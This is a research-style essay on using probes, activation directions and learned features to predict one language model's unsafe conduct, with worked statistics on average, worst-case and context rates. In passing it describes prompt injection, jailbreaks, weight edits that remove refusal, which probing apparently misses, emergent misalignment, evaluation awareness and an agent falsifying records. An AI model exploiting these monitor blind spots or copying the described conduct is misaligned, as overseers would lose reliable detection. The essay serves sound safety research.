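# Predicting one AI model's unsafe conduct from its internals: average rate, worst case or particular contexts

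## Three things a prediction about one model can mean

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software draws one. The same model can chat with a person or, given tools such as a code editor and a command line, work through long tasks on its own as an agent. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and keep to their instructions, but models still sometimes assist with a crime, deceive a user or take an action that nobody authorised.

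Researchers usually find out how a model behaves by testing it and reading what it writes, but they also study its internals. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, can record its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes while it processes a text. Some patterns in the activations accompany unsafe behaviour, and researchers hope to use them to predict what a given model will do. They may want to predict how often the model misbehaves on average, how badly it behaves on its worst input, or how it behaves in one kind of work, and evidence for one of these predictions can be useless for another.

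### A probability for every input

Because software draws the tokens at random, a model can refuse a request once and comply with the same request a minute later. Whether a model misbehaves on an input x therefore has no yes-or-no answer. It has a misbehaviour probability:

p(x) = Pr[ B(o) = 1 ]

Here o is an output the model produces in response to x, and B(o) is 1 if that output shows the unsafe behaviour in question and 0 if not. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity the elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query-risk. The input x is everything the model receives: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far, and anything its tools have returned.

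For many inputs, p(x) is small but not zero. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without jailbreaks (wording crafted to get round a refusal). When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled for each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, so a test with one answer per request could not show the difference between the two models.

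For other inputs, p(x) is nearer the middle of its range. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts changed label at least once among refusal, partial help and full compliance. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in graphics chips and noise in the AI judge that labelled the answers. Results also differed between judges. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge found label changes on 32% of prompts and another on 27.3%. A value of p(x) is therefore meaningful only for a specified model, set of sampling settings, behaviour and judge.

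### Average rate, worst case, context rate

Nobody can list p(x) for every possible input, so any statement about what a model will do summarizes those values. Three summaries matter here, and each has a part that someone must specify before the number means anything.

The **average rate** weights each input by how common it is:

A(D) = Σ D(x) · p(x)

The context distribution D, which gives the share of each kind of input, has to be specified. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use recent ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off at a user's message and let an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. Their D leaves out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and OpenAI's coding product Codex, so their rates describe chat and provide little information about unattended programming. In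 *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) build an artificial D by turning random numbers into prompts, and use it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output. Because the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the prompt distribution, they treat a failure probability as a property of the two together. They warn against reading their figures as rates in real use.

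The **worst case** ignores how common an input is:

W(S) = max p(x), over all x in S

The worst case depends on S, the set of inputs considered, and small changes to S can change the answer a great deal. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without adversarial intent. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a harm probability of about one in a million on the original wording and 0.19 on the most harmful rewording. A report could use "worst-case risk on harmful requests" to mean the worst case over the original questions or the worst case over their paraphrases, which are different quantities. Jones and colleagues define S as n inputs sampled from a distribution, and their worst-query risk is the highest p(x) among those inputs. This risk tends to grow with n, and they extrapolate the growth with extreme-value statistics.

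Red teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, also bears on the worst case. If the search finds such an input x, then W(S) is at least p(x). As Eshra and colleagues point out, the search does not give the probability of meeting such an input in a stated distribution, so even many red-team successes cannot be turned into an average rate.

The **context rate** is an average taken inside one class of situations k, such as coding with tools:

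C(k) = Σ D(x | k) · p(x)

Here D(x | k) is the share of input x among the inputs that belong to context k. The boundary of k and the mix of inputs inside it still have to be specified. Contexts can be divided by product, system prompt, the actions available to the model or the subject of the request, and these divisions overlap. Larsen sorted prompts by subject after the fact, using keyword matching. Requests for copyrighted text received full compliance 45.9% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B complied in 5.9% of responses across the whole prompt set. A different keyword list would have changed both the boundary and the rate.

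The three summaries constrain one another, but only loosely. If w(k) is the share of context k in all traffic, then A = Σ w(k) · C(k). So the average rate can't exceed the highest context rate, and no context rate can exceed the worst case over the same inputs. A low worst case therefore guarantees a low average, but a low average only weakly limits the worst case. An input class with share w and misbehaviour probability p contributes w · p to the average, so p can be at most A/w. For rare inputs, that limit may exceed 1 and so rule out nothing.

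### A worked example

Two invented models, the uneven model and the flat model, receive the same three kinds of traffic. Ordinary chat makes up 98.99% of inputs, agentic coding 1%, and inputs with some rare trigger, such as an odd combination of instructions, 0.01%. For simplicity, the uneven model's p(x) is constant within each kind of traffic but differs between kinds. The flat model's p(x) is the same for every input.

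| Kind of input | Share of traffic | p(x), uneven model | Failures per million inputs | p(x), flat model | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 98.99% | 0.00001 | about 10 | 0.00016 | about 158 |
| Agentic coding | 1% | 0.01 | 100 | 0.00016 | about 2 |
| Rare trigger | 0.01% | 0.5 | 50 | 0.00016 | about 0.02 |
| All traffic | 100% | 0.00016 on average | about 160 | 0.00016 | 160 |

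Both models have an average rate of about 1.6 in 10,000. That is plausible for a real product, since Williams and colleagues measured 35.2 cases per 100,000 of one form of cheating by GPT-5.4 in live ChatGPT traffic, or about 3.5 in 10,000. But the uneven model's coding rate is 1%, roughly 60 times the flat model's, and its worst case is 50%, about 3,000 times the flat model's. For the trigger, the ceiling A/w is 0.00016 divided by 0.0001, or 1.6. Because this is above 1, the average rate does not rule out the uneven model failing on the trigger every time.

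Which difference between the models matters depends on who sends the inputs. If 10,000 inputs arrive at random from the stated traffic, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − A)^10,000, or about 80%, for both models, regardless of their worst cases. An attacker who has learned the trigger can make the uneven model fail on half of attempts on average, but would need about 6,000 attempts for one expected failure from the flat model. A software company that uses the models only for coding would see a failure rate of 1% from the uneven model and 0.016% from the flat one.

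The average also changes when usage changes, even if the model stays the same. If coding grows from 1% to 10% of traffic, at the expense of chat, the uneven model's average rises more than sixfold, to about 11 in 10,000, while the flat model's average stays the same. The rate within each context doesn't change in this example, but it can also depend on the mix of sessions in that context. If a fifth of coding sessions run unattended and all the coding failures happen in those, the 1% failure rate for coding is an average of 5% for unattended sessions and zero for the rest.

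### What counts as a signal

From here on, "signal" means a number or description that researchers read from a model's activations or weights and treat as evidence about its conduct. Four kinds appear repeatedly in the literature.

A **probe** is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers collect labeled texts, for example deceptive and honest answers, record the activations for each, and fit the classifier to tell the labels apart. The probe then gives each new text a score. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such probes generally supply correlational evidence. Accurate classification shows that the activations carry information about deception, but not whether the model uses that information when it deceives.

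A **direction** in activation space can be computed without a classifier. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) pairs harmful questions with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. The direction is the average activation on the harmful questions minus the average on the harmless ones. Projecting any activation onto it measures how far that activation lies toward the harmful side.

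A **learned feature** comes from a method that uses no labels, such as a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers interpret each entry by reading the texts that activate it most. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One entry, which they named the toxic persona, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to GPT-4o's activations made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions of the model suppressed such answers, so the evidence is more than correlational.

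A **text description** is the newest kind. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a single activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from those words alone. They reward descriptions that allow the activation to be rebuilt accurately. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions pointed to evaluation awareness (a model's representation that it is being tested) in cases where the model had written nothing about being tested. The descriptions also contain invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, one might name a king the passage never mentions. The theme is usually right, so the team looks for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

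### Scores for a model and scores for an input

Researchers can use any of these tools to answer a question about a single input or about a whole model. The two uses are easy to confuse because both may rely on the same direction or feature.

An input-level signal scores one prompt, reply or record of an agent's actions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that Google runs on user-facing versions of Gemini to catch misuse. Probes that worked on short inputs had trouble with long ones until the designers changed them. *AgentDecept* (2026) applies probes to the records of AI agents working under pressure. Its falsification probe has an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a case with falsification scores higher than a case without it about 98% of the time. At a threshold that raises a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, the probe catches 56.8% of the falsifying records,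 and at a 1% false-alarm rate it catches 18.9%. The probe uses activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed Gemini's records afterwards, so the result shows what can be detected from a transcript, not from Gemini's own internals. A probe's score ranks cases but is not a value of p(x). Turning it into a probability requires calibration, which means checking that cases with a predicted probability of 2% turn out badly about 2% of the time.

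A model-level signal gives one number for the whole model. Messenger projects the activations for 16 pairs of harmful and harmless questions onto the harm direction and measures the gap between the two averages, in units of their pooled standard deviation. The idea is that safety training pulls the two groups apart and tampering may push them back together. Across 14 models, a wider gap went with less compliance on 20 harmful requests (r = −0.546). The relation is noisy, and the rank correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. One tampered model complied 97% of the time despite a wide gap of 5.45 standard deviations.

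The toxic-persona feature works at both levels. It activates strongly on individual jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a character. Wang and colleagues also measured how much its activation rose after further training, averaged over 44 test questions, and this average separated every misaligned version of GPT-4o they examined from every aligned one. The average activation rose when as little as 5% of the added training data was bad, while the misalignment score on the same questions was still 0%.

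Input-level scores can be averaged over a distribution, searched for a maximum or grouped by context, so in principle they can inform all three summaries. For a model-level number, researchers fix the summary when they choose the prompts used to compute it and the behaviour to compare it with. Messenger's gap tracks an average rate over 20 equally weighted harmful requests, which is far from the average over any real traffic. The probe in *AgentDecept* tracks whether one particular record contains a falsehood.

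So a report that some signal "correlates with misbehaviour" is incomplete unless it specifies which summary of p(x) the signal correlates with, and whether the comparison was across models, across contexts or within one context. Studies differ on both points, often without noting it. A signal that tracked the average rate perfectly would be the same for the uneven model and the flat model.

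## Why the level at which a correlation was measured matters

Researchers compute the correlation between a signal and misbehaviour from pairs of measurements, one of each. A pair can describe a whole model, a model in one context, or a single run, and the correlation applies only at the level the pairs describe. A signal that ranks models accurately by misbehaviour may therefore be useless for finding the contexts in which a particular model is dangerous.

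A **between-model correlation** uses one pair per model, as in Messenger's comparison of 14 models. A **between-context correlation** uses one pair per context for a single model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), for instance, averages its signal over many questions to get one score for each system prompt. A **within-context correlation** uses one pair per run in a single model and context, where the runs repeat one input or use near-identical inputs. A **pooled correlation** combines runs from several models and contexts, so it mixes all three.

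### Splitting the covariance

The mixture has an exact form. Let S be the signal on a run, and let Y be 1 if the run shows the unsafe behaviour and 0 if not. Their covariance is the average product of their deviations from their own means, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. For runs from several models m and contexts k, the covariance is a sum of three terms:

Cov(S, Y) = Cov[ S̄(m), A(m) ] + E[ Cov( S̄(m,k), C(m,k) | m ) ] + E[ Cov( S, Y | m, k ) ]

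Here S̄(m) is the average signal of model m, and A(m) is its average rate. S̄(m,k) and C(m,k) are the same averages within context k, and E is the average over models and contexts, weighted by number of runs. From left to right, the terms are the between-model, between-context and within-context parts. Each can be positive, zero or negative regardless of the others.

Sometimes a study's design forces a term to zero. Messenger's signal is one number per model, so it cannot vary between contexts or runs, and only the between-model term is left. Researchers read some other signals at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that activations at this position can predict how strongly a prompt brings out a trait, and *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* uses the same position. Apart from rounding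 differences, these activations are the same every time the model receives the same input, so a signal based on them can't correlate with which repeats of an input go badly, however well it separates one prompt from another.

Two invented models show how terms can have opposite signs. Each has two contexts with equal numbers of runs.

| Model and context | Signal | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
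| Model A, chat | 1 | 4% |
| Model A, coding | 2 | 2% |
| Model B, chat | 4 | 10% |
| Model B, coding | 5 | 8% |

Model A averages a signal of 1.5 and a rate of 3%, and model B averages 4.5 and 9%. The rate rises by 2 percentage points per unit of signal between the models but falls by 2 points within each model. With rates in percentage points, the covariance is 4.5 between models and −0.5 between contexts within a model, for a total of 4. The correlation over the four rows is 0.8, which most readers would take as good evidence for the signal.

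A company choosing between the two models would be right to prefer the one with the lower signal. But a developer who already runs model B and uses the signal to decide which context to supervise would wrongly choose coding. Something like this could happen if the signal measured how strongly a model represents a request as harmful. Training on harmful material might strengthen that representation in model B and also make the model more likely to comply. Within either model, though, a stronger representation on a given request still makes refusal more likely.

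### From groups to individuals

A correlation across groups can differ in size, and even in sign, from the correlation across individuals. Robinson showed this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 United States census. Across nine large regions, the share of residents who were Black and the share who were illiterate had a correlation of 0.946. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. For birthplace, the sign changed. Regions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (−0.619), although foreign-born individuals were somewhat more likely to be illiterate (0.118). Statisticians now call inferring the individual relation from the regional one the ecological fallacy.

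Robinson explains that the number of foreign-born people in a region and the number of illiterate people do not determine how many people were both. Similarly, a model's average signal and average rate of unsafe conduct do not determine whether the runs with high signals were the unsafe ones.

Robinson also gives an equation linking the correlations. Rearranged, and with the symbols used here, it is the covariance split for two levels, written in terms of correlations:

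r = η(S) · η(Y) · r_b + √(1 − η(S)²) · √(1 − η(Y)²) · r_w

The pooled correlation is r, the correlation between group averages is r_b, and the average correlation within groups is r_w. The share of the signal's variance that lies between groups is η(S)², and η(Y)² is the same share for the outcome. In the table of invented models, both shares are 0.9, r_b is 1 and r_w is −1, so r = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Because most of the variance lies between groups, the reversed relation within them lowers r by only 0.1.

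The size of the groups also affects the correlation. Robinson's correlation fell from 0.946 to 0.773 when he used 48 states instead of nine regions. Merging small areas into large ones averages out the differences within them, which usually raises the correlation between the averages. Sorting prompts into a few broad contexts should therefore give a stronger between-context correlation than sorting the same prompts into many narrow ones, even if the model and the signal stay the same.

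In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar set out the conditions under which a group result carries over to an individual, and he restates them in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (2015). He compares measuring many people at one time with measuring one person at many times. For normally distributed processes, the two give the same results only if the process is stable over time, with a constant mean and no trend or cycle, and every person follows exactly the same dynamics. Statisticians call such a process ergodic. If either condition fails, Molenaar concludes, no lawful relation connects the group's structure with the individual's. A group result may still be true of a particular person, but nobody can know that without measuring the person.

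If models are treated like people and runs like occasions, stability can be partly achieved. With fixed weights and settings, repeated runs of one input all come from the same distribution, but the steps of a long agent session don't, because the session's history keeps growing. Sameness across models is much harder to defend. Models from different developers differ in architecture, training data and safety training, so there's little reason to expect the same relation between signal and conduct in all of them. Lightly modified copies of a single base model come closer to meeting this assumption.

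Even if a relation is the same within every individual, the relation across individuals can differ from it when their averages differ. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give the example of a diary study in which everyone becomes less anxious after a drink, by the same amount. In a survey on a single evening, the people who drank more are more anxious, because people differ in how much they usually drink and how anxious they usually are. Models A and B also have the same slope, −2, but different averages.

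### Probes that track the situation

Studies of probes usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC), the measure quoted earlier for the falsification probe. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe that scores every case of the behaviour above every case without it gets 1.

An AUC is an average over pairs of runs, so it also splits by level. Some pairs compare two runs of the same input, and the rest compare runs of different inputs. The pairs from different inputs nearly always outnumber the others. If 100 inputs are run 10 times each and half the runs on every input go badly, there are 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of a bad run with a good one, and only 100 × 5 × 5 = 2,500 of them, or 1%, share an input. A probe that can't separate runs of the same input at all would therefore lose almost nothing in pooled AUC.

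*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) separates comparisons between questions from comparisons within a question for scores meant to show whether a model's answer is right. For one score, the logit gap, the AUC was 0.801 when the two answers being compared belonged to different questions, 0.583 when they belonged to the same question, and 0.799 when all pairs were pooled. Pairs from different questions made up 99% of all pairs on average, and they gave the higher AUC in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score.

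Two further studies of right and wrong answers find that probes keep some predictive power when comparing answers to the same question. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the model answered each question 10 times, and a probe on its activations ranked right answers to a question above wrong ones well above chance, though less well than across all answers. Ranking answers by how often the model gave them worked about equally well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) pairs one right and one wrong answer to the same question and uses only the first 48 tokens of each. A probe on the activations picked out the right answer in 71% of 237 pairs, compared with 76% for a simple classifier that weighs the words in those tokens. Most of the probe's success came from pairs in which the model committed to an answer earlier in the wrong response. On the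 other 52 pairs, the probe was right 52% of the time. None of these three studies concerns unsafe conduct, but the same arithmetic of pairs applies to it.

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) is the closest safety counterpart. It examines whether harmful text or actions can be predicted from a model's internals before the model produces them. One test used probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of an unsafe prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's reply for it to continue. The probes identified the prompt's domain with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's later behaviour reached an AUC of 0.801 and was 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

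If the model continues unsafely more often in some domains than in others, a probe that detects only the domain will have an AUC above 0.5 for behaviour. It will rank prompts from a less safe domain above prompts from a safer one, without identifying which prompts within a domain lead to harm. The transfer results fit this explanation. When Fomin and colleagues trained a probe on one domain and applied it to another, it gave no improvement for five of the six ordered pairs of domains.

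In another of their tests, the direction in activation space between Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and a fine-tuned version of it distinguished the two models with an AUC of 1.000. But when this direction was used as an alarm, it did not cross the threshold in any of the 342 prefill cases where the model continued the unsafe text. A signal that separated the models perfectly therefore gave no warning in any of these cases. It could still weakly order cases below the threshold, so the correlation within a model may not be exactly zero.

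Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, offers an explanation for such failures that leaves more hope for probes. Sinha studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. An agent can be exposed to an injection without obeying it. Sinha ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on office tasks and got 141 cases in which the agent obeyed an injection, 99 in which it was exposed to one but did not obey, and 40 with no attack. A probe was trained to separate the cases where the agent obeyed from all the rest. It distinguished the exposed-but-safe cases from those with no attack perfectly (AUC 1.000), but its AUC for predicting, before the agent acted, whether an attacked agent would obey was only 0.672.

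The training comparison had mixed two questions, whether an attack was present and whether the model obeyed it, and the probe mostly learned the first. Sinha then trained probes only on attacked cases, labeled by whether the model obeyed. A logistic probe reached 0.853. Part of the gain over the earlier 0.672 came from changing the classifier, since the simpler kind of probe used there rose only to 0.763. A classifier given only the prompt text reached 0.855, so the activations added no accuracy. When Sinha kept all cases from the same user task together in either the training or the test data, the logistic probe fell to 0.795 and the text classifier to 0.780.

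Sinha did not rerun the data of Fomin and colleagues, so this remains a possible explanation for their result. The results on other models suggest that it is hard to predict what a probe will learn from a mixed comparison. On Mistral-7B the probe learned to predict obedience but ranked exposure backwards, and on OLMo-2-7B it tracked both. All the agents ran at temperature zero, so these figures concern differences between cases and can't show which of several runs of the same case would go wrong.

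### The wording of the prompts behind a signal

Comparisons between models have another weakness, because they assume that the signal measures the same thing in each model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tests this assumption for evaluation awareness. The usual method computes a direction as Messenger does, but from prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use. It scores a model by how well that direction separates new prompts of the two types. Researchers then ask whether larger models score higher.

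Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and combined them into 36 wordings around identical task text. The activations came from four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and all scoring used the same 400 test items. The correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the wording, and was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. Two published studies had reported opposite trends with size, and both of their correlations fall within this range.

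Correlations over four models can vary widely by chance, and Noël accepts that sign changes alone would prove little. But when Noël split the test items into halves and recomputed the slopes, each wording gave nearly the same slope on both halves (reliability 0.874), so the slope is a stable result of the wording. The range also included both negative and positive values on six Qwen3 models (−0.622 to +0.999) and four OLMo-2 models (−0.843 to +0.995).

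Only 0.8% of the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores came from stable differences between the models. Far more came from the interaction between model and wording, which means that the ranking of the models changed with the wording. Adding test items would not fix this, but averaging over wordings would help. Noël estimates that a defensible ranking needs about nine wordings, on a generous assumption about how much the models truly differ. In addition, a classifier that only counted words separated the two types of test item with an AUC of 0.993, so a direction can score well on them by picking up the format of the prompt.

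Of the two published trends, the one covering 15 models held up better. Its correlation with model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when Noël corrected for the practice of reporting each model's best layer. A stronger check would need prompts and computing power that Noël did not have.

Noël compares the signal with model size rather than misbehaviour, but a change of wording that reorders the models on the signal would also change the signal's between-model correlation with their misbehaviour rates. Deception probes are similarly sensitive to the prompt. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of system prompt accounts for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, and the choice of training data for 2.5%. The paper attributes this to different prompts bringing out different kinds of deceptive intent, such as outright lying or concealment. Given Noël's results, it seems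 at least as likely that some of the difference comes from the wording itself.

### How much prediction randomness allows

Even a perfect signal has a ceiling. For one model and inputs X drawn from a stated distribution, the variance of the outcome Y splits in two:

Var(Y) = Var[ p(X) ] + E[ p(X) · (1 − p(X)) ]

Someone who knew p(x) for every input could predict the variation that comes from differences in p(x). The rest comes from random token sampling, which no measurement taken before the model starts writing can predict.

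Randomness between runs on the same input often accounts for much more of the variance in single outcomes than differences between inputs do. Suppose half the inputs have a misbehaviour probability of 0.1 and half have 0.3. The total variance is 0.16, and differences between inputs contribute 0.01 of it, or about 6%. A signal equal to p(x), the misbehaviour probability on input x, would give both rates exactly, yet its correlation with single outcomes would be only 0.25 and its AUC about 0.66. A modest AUC for single outcomes may therefore mean that the signal is poor or that the outcomes are mostly random, and distinguishing the two requires repeated runs.

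In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure how random a fixed model's errors are. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, generally sampling each question at least 30 times. They split the error on each question into bias, which comes from consistently wrong answers, and variance, which comes from inconsistent ones. The share due to variance rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could have been because harder questions call for more reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or coding task. The longer attempts were again less consistent. When a safety question raised the prospect of disconnection, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample. The models are from mid-2025, and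 as Hägele and colleagues note, the method needs a well-defined correct answer, which open-ended conduct often lacks.

If an unsafe behaviour either occurs (1) or doesn't (0), the correct outcome is 0, and the behaviour occurs with probability p on an input, then the mean squared error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). Variance therefore accounts for a share 1 − p of the error. For a behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs, that share is 98%, even if the model carries out the same deliberate plan each time. A high variance share limits how well single runs can be predicted in advance, but it is not evidence that the misbehaviour is aimless or mild.

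### Which level each target needs

Researchers need a between-model correlation to predict a new model's **average rate** of unsafe conduct from a signal fitted to other models. Every model in the comparison has to face the same distribution of contexts, or differences in traffic will look like differences in conduct. The signal also has to mean the same thing in each model. Experiments within a single model can't establish a between-model correlation, but they can help researchers estimate the average rate by predicting the rate in each context and averaging those rates, weighted by traffic.

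For a **context rate**, the relevant evidence is a between-context correlation within the same model. A correlation across other models can substitute for it only if someone has shown that the relation inside those models has the same slope and baseline as in the new one. A high pooled AUC is weak support because a probe can achieve it by detecting the domain. If the contexts of interest are themselves domains, detecting them may be enough, provided someone has measured the rate in each.

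Predicting the **worst case** requires a relation between the signal and p(x) that holds across individual inputs, including near-identical rewordings within one context, and that still holds where p(x) is highest. Ordinary correlations give little evidence about the inputs with the highest p(x). For the uneven model described earlier, a random sample of 1,000 inputs from its traffic would contain the rare trigger that sets the worst case only about one time in ten, so a correlation computed on that sample would usually exclude it.

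None of the three targets requires a correlation across repeated runs of the same input, because p(x) is already an average over those runs. A monitor that has to stop a particular run does require that correlation, and it must use activations from after the run has begun.

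## Predicting the average rate

Researchers can estimate an average rate from a signal in two ways. They can measure the signal and the misbehaviour rate in many models, fit the relation between them, and predict a new model's rate from its signal alone. Or they can run a detector over one model's traffic, count the flags, and correct the count for the detector's errors. The alternative to both methods is plain testing, which means running the model many times and counting the failures.

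### From fourteen models to a fifteenth

Messenger's comparison of 14 open models is a small but unusually complete attempt to predict conduct across models. The models have 1 to 9 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven are ordinary instruction-tuned models, and two are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse. Outsiders modified the other five to refuse less. Two of those are "abliterated", meaning that someone found the direction in activation space associated with refusal and edited the weights to suppress it. Three are "uncensored" fine-tunes, made by further training.

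The signal is the gap between a model's activations on harmful and harmless questions, measured at whichever middle layer makes it widest. To measure conduct, Messenger gave each model 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and had it answer each one once, always choosing the most probable next token. A program counted a reply as a refusal if the first 250 characters contained a stock refusal phrase. Compliance ranged from 5% for Google's gemma-2-9b-it to 100% for an abliterated version of the same model. The correlation between gap and compliance is −0.546 (p = 0.043), and the rank (Spearman) correlation is −0.423 (p = 0.13).

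Knowing the gap for a fifteenth model would narrow the spread of its likely compliance rates by only about 16%. The gap explains about 30% of the variance in compliance rates across the 14 models (r² ≈ 0.30), so the standard deviation of the remaining error is √(1 − r²), or about 0.84, times the original. That reduces it from 33 percentage points to 27 or 28.

A straight line through Messenger's data predicts 56% compliance for a new model with a gap of 5 standard deviations. The 95% prediction interval covers 0% to 100%, and even the 80% interval runs from 16% to 96%. For a gap of 1, the line predicts 87%, and the 95% interval excludes only rates below about 20%.

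With 14 models, the correlation is uncertain, and the 95% interval for r runs from about −0.83 to −0.02. An r of −0.83 would shrink the spread of likely rates by 44%, while −0.02 would leave it almost unchanged. Messenger recommends at least 30 models for future work. That would estimate r more precisely, but if r stayed near −0.55, the prediction for the next model would hardly improve. Halving the spread would require a correlation of about 0.87 in either direction.

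Some of the scatter is measurement error. When Messenger resampled the 16 question pairs, the 95% intervals for the gap had a median width of 3.36 standard deviations. The method also picks the direction that best separates those pairs, which biases the gap upward. One Llama model had a reported gap of 8.37, above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. The compliance rate is also imprecise, because with 20 requests its standard error is about 11 percentage points for a model that complies half the time. Better measurement would probably strengthen the correlation somewhat.

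It would not remove the worst exceptions. The tampered model that complied 97% of the time despite its wide gap is DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Messenger searched layers from 20% to 90% of the network's depth, and the gap never fell below 4.01. The abliterated Gemma has a gap of 4.54, close to the original's 4.66, yet it complied with all 20 requests. Gemma's direction had rotated, so comparing it with a trusted copy of the original exposes the change. But DarkIdol's direction, like its gap, looked intact, and Messenger concludes that probing the middle layers can't detect this kind of modification. The gap measures whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model can do that and still comply.

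Messenger also used the gap to sort models into three levels: safety training intact, weakened or absent. For each of the 14 models, Messenger set the thresholds using the other 13, then checked whether the model's level matched the one expected from its published category. The levels matched for 10 models, or 71%, with a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 92%. Labelling every model "intact" would have matched 50%. In two of the four mismatches, the model's behaviour fit the gap better than the category. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 is categorised as an ordinary instruction-tuned model, but its gap was only 1.39 and it complied 95% of the time. An abliterated Llama was rated worse than its category, and it complied 93% of the time. The other two mismatches were DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma, which were both rated intact.

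### Which models belong in the comparison

Predicting a fifteenth model's rate from the other 14 assumes that signal and conduct are related in the same way in the new model. In Messenger's data, the strength of that relationship depends heavily on which models are compared. The seven instruction-tuned models complied with 42% of requests on average, and the seven base and modified models with 90%. That division alone explains 57% of the variance in compliance, nearly twice as much as the gap does. Within the two groups, the gap explains only about 6% of the remaining variance.

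Among the instruction-tuned models the correlation is −0.56, but it falls to 0.04 in size when the Mistral model is removed. Among the base and modified models it is +0.73, so a wider gap goes with more compliance. With only six or seven models in each group, these values don't mean much individually, but together they suggest that the overall correlation of −0.546 mostly reflects the difference between models with working refusal training and models without it.

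That difference is the right one to use when checking a download of unknown origin, because a label such as "instruction-tuned" may be false. A developer predicting how often its next instruction-tuned model will comply already knows the model's group, so the best evidence is the six ordinary models, where the gap has no visible relation to compliance.

OpenAI's toxic-persona feature comes from a much narrower comparison, in which every model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues were studying emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model malicious on unrelated questions. They ranked the features of their sparse autoencoder by how much each one's activation rose after bad training. They then added the top 1,000 to GPT-4o's activations one at a time and kept the 10 that most strongly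 controlled misalignment. For some of these, the rise on a single prompt was enough to separate the aligned models from the misaligned ones.

The cleaner result is not surprising, because a common ancestor removes much of the variation that complicates Messenger's comparison. But Wang and colleagues selected the feature using some of the same models that they then sorted, and sorting models into aligned and misaligned does not show how often the models in either group misbehave. They also point out that they knew which behaviour to look for, that it was easy to elicit, and that they compared models before and after only a brief fine-tuning.

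There is some evidence that the result generalizes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) produced emergent misalignment in four models, at rates between 17% and 35%, and in all four the features that rose included ones for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. But the study had to pick about 30 candidate features separately for each model, so a threshold fitted to GPT-4o could not simply be applied to another model.

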